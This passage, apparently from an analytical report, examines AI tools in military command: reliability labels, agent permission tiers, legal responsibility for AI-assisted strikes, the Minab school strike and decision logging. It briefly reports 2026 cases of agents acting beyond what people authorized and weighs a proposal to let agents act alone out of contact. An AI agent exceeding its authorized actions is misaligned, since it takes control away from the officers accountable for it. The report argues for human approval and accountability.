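Stating uncertainty also affects people, at least trained ones. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the label made little difference to comparable civilians. But the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other, so the cadets were responding to an empty claim of reliability that they could not check. A displayed score of 92 percent helps only if about 92 of every 100 nominations with that score turn out to be right, so an army has to test the scores before showing them.

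Another remedy is to make the officer record an estimate before seeing the tool's answer. For the farmhouse, the officer would watch the video and mark the building as civilian, military or unclear, and only then see the nomination. If the two disagreed, the case would go to a second officer. The idea is sensible, but the aircraft experiments cannot show that it works, because every participant answered first and no comparison group saw the advice immediately. Recording an estimate also takes time, so a headquarters could require it for targets near civilians and skip it for a tank in an open field.

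The West Point results, with the doubts already mentioned, give some support for training, as does the experience with Patriot, where drills taught crews to react quickly instead of questioning the system. Good training would show officers the tool's typical mistakes and include false nominations for them to catch. The US Army seems to be at an early stage of training its staff to use AI. Soldiers complained about a lack of training after the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025. Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, told DefenseScoop that its biggest success in AI training was a "lunch and learn" session every other week, which hundreds of people join in an Army of more than a million personnel.

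Some of these remedies have to be in the contract, because a brigade cannot add a link to the original video if the supplier never built one. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system reaches the field. The second Patriot shootdown supports this, since late changes did not prevent it. But the claim goes too far for software that the Army updates often, and a commander can change the threshold or add reviewers at any time.

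### What an agent may do unasked

Review becomes harder when the tool is an agent, meaning a model with software that lets it use other programs and carry out several steps toward a goal. A planning tool only ranks the three crossings, but an agent might also update the shared map, request a drone flight over the central road and reserve fuel for the trucks. By the time an officer looks at the plan, other units may already be acting on it.

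Armies can deal with this by giving the agent separate permissions for separate kinds of action.

| Action | Example | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search the engineers' surveys | Allowed without asking, within the user's own access rights |
| Draft | Write an order for the crossing | Allowed without asking, if the draft goes only to the user |
| Change shared data | Mark the central road as impassable | The officer responsible for the map approves |
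| Direct people or equipment | Send a drone to look at the farmhouse again | A named officer approves each request |
| Start an attack | Pass the farmhouse to the guns | The agent has no technical means of doing so |

The limits should be built into the agent's account, not only written in its instructions. In 2026, companies reported several cases of agents doing more than people had authorized. The Army already enforces some limits on its human users through software, which Garciga said usually catches people who, for example, attempt intelligence work on a platform that is not ready for it.

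If an agent needs approval for every action and makes 40 requests an hour, the officer again has 90 seconds for each and will probably start approving them without checking. The agent should ask mainly about actions that are hard to undo. It should also request a drone flight and a fuel reservation separately, so the officer can accept one and refuse the other.

Nichols (2026) goes much further in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, arguing that commanders should treat agents as subordinates, qualify them on real missions and let them pursue the commander's intent even when out of contact. His own experience comes from a hobby, a set of agents in his basement that search for cheap computer hardware. He also cites published test results in which Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a much older model had solved.

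That unevenness is a good reason to qualify agents task by task, as Nichols proposes, but a poor reason to let them act alone, because an agent that succeeds at a hard task may still fail at an easy one. A human subordinate who loses contact can notice that the situation has changed and can answer for the decision later, whereas Nichols accepts that the commander must own all the risk of what an agent does. If a brigade loses its link to the division, its agents can keep searching and drafting for the brigade's staff. But if an agent loses contact with that staff, its permission to direct people or equipment should expire until an officer renews it.

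## Who answers for a decision made with AI

An AI model may misidentify a farmhouse as a command post, and a brigade may then shell it and kill a family. The officer who accepted the model's target nomination, the commander who set the confidence threshold and the company that trained the model would all have contributed. Military doctrine makes the commander responsible for the whole operation. Courts and disciplinary boards apply narrower tests, and under many of them a person is not liable for an honest mistake.

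### The legal tests

| Form of responsibility | Who may be liable | What an accuser has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The commander's own orders | The commander who ordered the strike | The commander meant to hit civilians or, on some readings of the law, recklessly risked it |
| Command responsibility | The commander, for a subordinate's crime | The commander knew or should have known of the crime and failed to prevent or punish it |
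| Precautions in attack | Mainly the state, for those who planned or decided on the attack | They left out a feasible step to verify the target or reduce the harm |
| Military discipline | Any member of the force | The person broke an order or neglected a duty |
| State responsibility | The attacking state | Its forces broke an international obligation |
| Supplier liability | The company | The product was defective, and no special protection for military contractors applies |

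Command responsibility is a poor fit for the farmhouse case. Article 87 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires commanders to prevent, stop and report breaches of the law of war by people under their command. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not excuse superiors who knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and who did not take all feasible measures against it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, has a similar rule for commanders who "should have known".

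Both rules require wrongdoing by a subordinate. A tool is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If the officer honestly believed the farmhouse was a command post, there is probably no crime for the commander to answer for. The doctrine would apply if officers were approving buildings they knew to be homes and the commander ignored it. The United States has joined neither treaty, but it has long accepted the doctrine. An American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in 1945 for failing to control his troops.

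Article 57 of the Protocol is more useful here. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes staff officers, to do everything feasible to verify a target. Lawyers generally take "feasible" to mean practicable at the time. If opening the full drone video takes two minutes and nobody is shelling the brigade, the officer should open it.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) argues that the law leaves a loophole for accidents. Nobody is criminally liable for a wartime act without willful wrongdoing, and a state is not responsible without a breach of international law. The loophole is somewhat narrower than this, because a state can breach the duty of precaution even if nobody meant any harm. But Crootof points out that a finding against a state does not guarantee its victims any money, and she proposes separate mechanisms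 to compensate them.

Discipline has a lower threshold, since American service members can commit dereliction of duty through negligence, and a commander can reprimand or remove an officer without a trial. It works best when the duty is clear. According to DeLaCerda, Navy guidance from 2023 recommends against any operational use of commercial language models, but it would be harder to punish an officer for ignoring a recommendation than for disobeying an order.

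Suppliers face the least legal risk. Crootof writes that military contractors are indemnified against product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. Under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a contractor can also avoid liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. The last condition gives a company a reason to report error rates it has already measured, but no reason to measure others.

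### What a commander should have known about errors

Suppose testers found that the targeting tool often mistakes farm buildings for command posts in snow, but their report never left the program office. Under the Protocol's wording, the commander can say he or she never had the information. The Rome Statute's wording is stricter, because a prosecutor can argue that the commander should have asked for it. Neither rule applies directly to a tool's errors, but an inquiry into precautions or negligence would also have to consider whether the commander had the information or should have asked for it.

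Some error rates are public. Maven, the targeting platform, correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. A commander who knew this and still gave officers only 30 seconds to review each target nomination in a snowstorm would struggle to claim that they were unaware of the risk. But the software has probably changed since 2024, and the figures do not show how many false targets remained after human review.

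General research gives a commander weaker warning about a particular tool. In Drinkall's experiment, simulated governments attacked civilian targets, but Drinkall says the experiment does not predict how proprietary systems adapted for military use would behave. A commander could fairly say that the experiment revealed little about the tool in the command post.

The brigade's own experience may be the best warning. If reviewers reject 12 of 40 nominations one night because the buildings are barns, the commander has evidence of a serious problem, whatever the official tests found. A good log therefore makes it harder for a commander to claim ignorance, so a careless commander has a reason not to keep one.

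A fair standard would require commanders to know the tested error rate of the software version in use, the conditions that raise it, and the threshold they have set. The army would have to supply the test results. If no tests exist, commanders should know that too, and treat each nomination as a lead for staff to investigate.

Even an accurate error rate does not measure whether the data is out of date. A model can recognize a building correctly while the database lists the wrong purpose for it.

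### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its report, so most of what outsiders know comes from officials who spoke to journalists.

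The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noted some of the changes in 2019, but in a tool not connected to the main target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. In 2020, GAO warned of its long-standing deficiencies, so the Pentagon, at least, should have known that its records could be badly out of date.

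Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, anonymous officials told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also relied on unnamed sources. Later, Bloomberg reported that investigators had found too much reliance on AI. Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

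These accounts are compatible if some people created the wrong label and others assumed the software would catch it. Hindustan Times reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, says it isn't responsible for the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software failed. The company has since built tools that re-check the intelligence behind a target, but this doesn't prove it had promised such a check before the strike. Only the contract could settle whose job the check was.

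In a non-binding report, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in another strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and rejects the idea of a "blameless mistake". Amnesty International says one such precaution would have been to wait until night, when the building would have been empty. It says that if the United States knew of the school and attacked without taking every feasible precaution, the attack was reckless and investigators must treat it as a possible war crime.

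But "the United States knew" can mean that someone in the government knew or that the officers who approved the strike knew. One analyst evidently knew the site had changed, while those officers reportedly remained confident that it was military. It is easier to hold a state responsible for what any of its offices knew than to convict an officer who never saw the note.

### The responsibility gap

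Philosophers have raised a broader worry that nobody may be fairly to blame for some of the harm machines do. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias considered machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. People are normally responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine changes its own rules through experience, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict and control it, so Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold them responsible for the result.

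Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot control what it learns later. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths in it, so using such a weapon would be wrong because nobody could fairly be held responsible.

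The farmhouse case differs from the cases Sparrow and Matthias describe. The officer can refuse the nomination, which Sparrow's commander could not do. A deployed model also normally keeps the same weights until somebody replaces it, so it isn't learning in the field as Matthias imagined. The problem of prediction remains, because an officer who can refuse a nomination may still have no way to tell that it is wrong.

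Much of the blame belongs to the officer if the full video was available and the officer never opened it. If the officer had only a cropped image and 90 seconds, more of it belongs to whoever designed the screen and set the pace. There would be a true gap in responsibility only if the army had tested the tool properly, the officer had checked everything available, and the tool had still failed in a way nobody could foresee. Armies already face something similar when a reliable informant is honestly mistaken, although an informant can explain the mistake afterwards. An agent that directs equipment while out of contact would come much closer to Sparrow's case.

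Armies usually say that the commander is always responsible for a decision made with AI. That establishes who must explain a strike to superiors and correct the headquarters' procedures, but not who deserves punishment. Blaming the commander for a fault that the supplier hid would be unfair and would protect the supplier.

Another answer is that responsibility is shared along a chain. The Minab school strike is a good example, if the officials quoted in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) and the other accounts are right.

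| Part of the process | Reported failure | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence records | The 2019 note never reached the target database | The agencies running the two systems |
| Schedule | Staff had days to assess more than 1,000 targets | The leaders who ordered the opening assault |
| Civilian-harm review | Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and did not review the site | The officials who cut the posts |
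| Software | Some staff expected Maven to find outdated intelligence | Central Command and Palantir, by agreeing who would check |
| Final reviews | Analysts, lawyers and commanders trusted the old label | The reviewers and the commander |

Preventing any one of these failures might have saved the school. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly warns against treating AI as a separate source of error, because it can amplify existing failures. When responsibility is shared, each person can blame the others. An army can reduce this problem by naming the person responsible for each step before the operation, including the check for old data.

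The most convincing reply, at least for a command post, is that the gap is mainly a lack of proof. In the farmhouse and Minab cases, identifiable people chose the data, the threshold, the schedule and the target. Investigators can hold them to account only if they can find out what each of them did and knew.

### A record of the river decision

An inquiry into the river crossing would need more than the order that sent the trucks. This invented record contains enough to reconstruct the decision.

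| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User and time | Plans officer, 01:12 |
| Query | "Which of the three sites should the brigade use to cross before dawn?" |
| Documents retrieved | Engineers' survey, two days old; enemy positions at 22:40; rainfall to 20:00; bridging equipment at 21:15. The system withheld one intelligence report because the officer lacked permission |
| Model version | Version 4.2; its digital fingerprint matches the approved file |
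| Settings | Concealment 50%, speed 30%, road condition 20%; the operations officer changed these at 19:30 |
| Output | Central site 7.7, southern 6.2, northern 5.5, with reasons and links |
| Edits | 01:31: the officer keeps the ranking and adds, "Road surveyed before the rain" |
| Approval | 01:50: the commander chooses the central site. "South gets us there after daylight. Engineers to check the road by 03:00" |
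| Outcome | 04:20: three trucks stuck on the approach road |

Investigators can see from the edit and the commander's reason that the commander knew the rain was a risk and ordered a check, so they should ask whether the engineers did it. Without the edit and the reason, they might conclude that nobody had noticed the rain. They can also open the withheld report to see whether it would have changed the choice.

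The settings matter just as much. Suppose the tool gave the central site 9 out of 10 for concealment, 8 for speed and 4 for its road:

0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.7

If investigators lower the road score to 1 because of the rain, the total drops only to 7.1, still above the southern site's 6.2. The outdated survey therefore did not decide the ranking. The operations officer had given road condition so little weight that even a flooded road would barely lower the total. Investigators without access to the settings would probably have blamed the engineers.

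*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026), which sets out the design for replaceable models, proposes a similar log. The log would record the model and version, prompts, any rules that the system triggered, human interventions and outcomes. Wei and Shu want the state to own it because a military that relies on a supplier's documentation may be unable to reconstruct why a model refused or changed an answer. Their proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it in a headquarters.

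### Why storage is not the obstacle

Text takes up very little space. If a headquarters has 200 users who each make 50 queries a day, and each record takes 20 kilobytes (KB), the daily total is:

200 × 50 × 20 KB = 200,000 KB, or 200 megabytes (MB)

A year of queries takes up 73 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. An hour of drone video at 5 megabits a second takes up about 2.25 GB, as much as 11 days of queries. The record can point to videos and long documents stored elsewhere, as long as nobody deletes or changes them.

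Sending the record can be harder than storing it. Sending 200 MB over a radio link that carries 64 kilobits a second would take about seven hours. A headquarters on the move may not have that long, and could lose its only copy if it is captured or has to wipe its systems in an emergency. Some systems never create a record. The early NGC2 prototype, for example, kept no log of what users did.

Model updates can also hinder an investigation. Investigators may want to repeat the river query, but by then the brigade could be using version 5. Because Palantir has added to Maven, today's software might flag the Minab school even if February's did not. An army should therefore keep every version it has used. Storing monthly updates of a 10 GB model would take only 120 GB a year. If a supplier runs the model on its own servers and won't hand over the weights, the contract should require the supplier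 to keep old versions working.

The same version of an AI system may answer a repeated query differently, because many systems choose words partly at random. The stored output is therefore the evidence of what the officer saw. Repeating the query many times can show only whether that answer was typical.

Missing reasons are harder to fix, since a log can show that an officer clicked "approve" after 14 seconds but not why. The model's written explanation cannot replace the officer's reasons, because it may not describe what produced the ranking. Requiring a paragraph for every approval would slow the staff, and they would soon copy phrases from earlier entries. A headquarters could ask for a one-sentence reason when a strike might harm civilians, the officer overrules the tool, or somebody has flagged a problem with the data.

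### The Army's records policy

Since 2025 the US Army has required system owners to keep prompts and AI-generated content as official records. Garciga, who signed the policy, told Breaking Defense that using an AI tool "doesn't absolve you from meeting those requirements". He thought commercial companies had already made AI better at keeping the records needed for oversight. In his view, the federal government was "a little bit behind the curve" because it had not updated its laws and policies for language models.

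The policy is a good start, but to explain the river decision, investigators would need the settings, the model version and the commander's reason as well as the prompts and answers. Suppliers have each added generative AI to Army software in their own way, so a brigade that uses three of their products could have three incompatible logs of one decision.

The policy also covers requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which almost anyone can file, including foreigners. A relative of the family in the farmhouse could ask for the record of the strike, but most of it would probably be exempt as classified information.

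### Secrecy and unpublished inquiries

No official inquiry in 2026 appears to have publicly disclosed how staff used an AI tool in a mistaken strike or a failed plan. The leaked accounts of Minab come closest, but they do not reveal what staff asked Maven about the school, what it displayed or which model version it used. According to The Decoder, earlier reports said that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but there is no public proof that it suggested the school.

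The Pentagon has described Maven in general terms. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that the system found the unit best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. This description helps outsiders understand what Maven does, but it does not explain the mistake.

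Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full record could reveal sources and show an enemy how to avoid detection. Investigators could still publish the age of the data, the time allowed for review and whether anyone questioned the target. Officials told Bloomberg that the Minab investigation had been nearly complete for months, and that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The report does not appear to have come out by early December.

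The purpose of an inquiry also limits what it can establish. The Army investigated an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait on March 1. Soldiers said commanders had ignored warnings about weak defenses. The inquiry did not concern an AI-assisted decision, but it shows how the Army examines a disputed one. An official said investigators had looked for facts rather than wrongdoing, which would have required a different approach, according to WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*. The investigators recommended no discipline. Their report runs to nearly 400 pages, and CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a heavily redacted copy.

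A draft House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the Minab report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of declaring the investigation finished. The Senate's draft also seeks the report's release. In October a Pentagon official said the investigation was still "ongoing".
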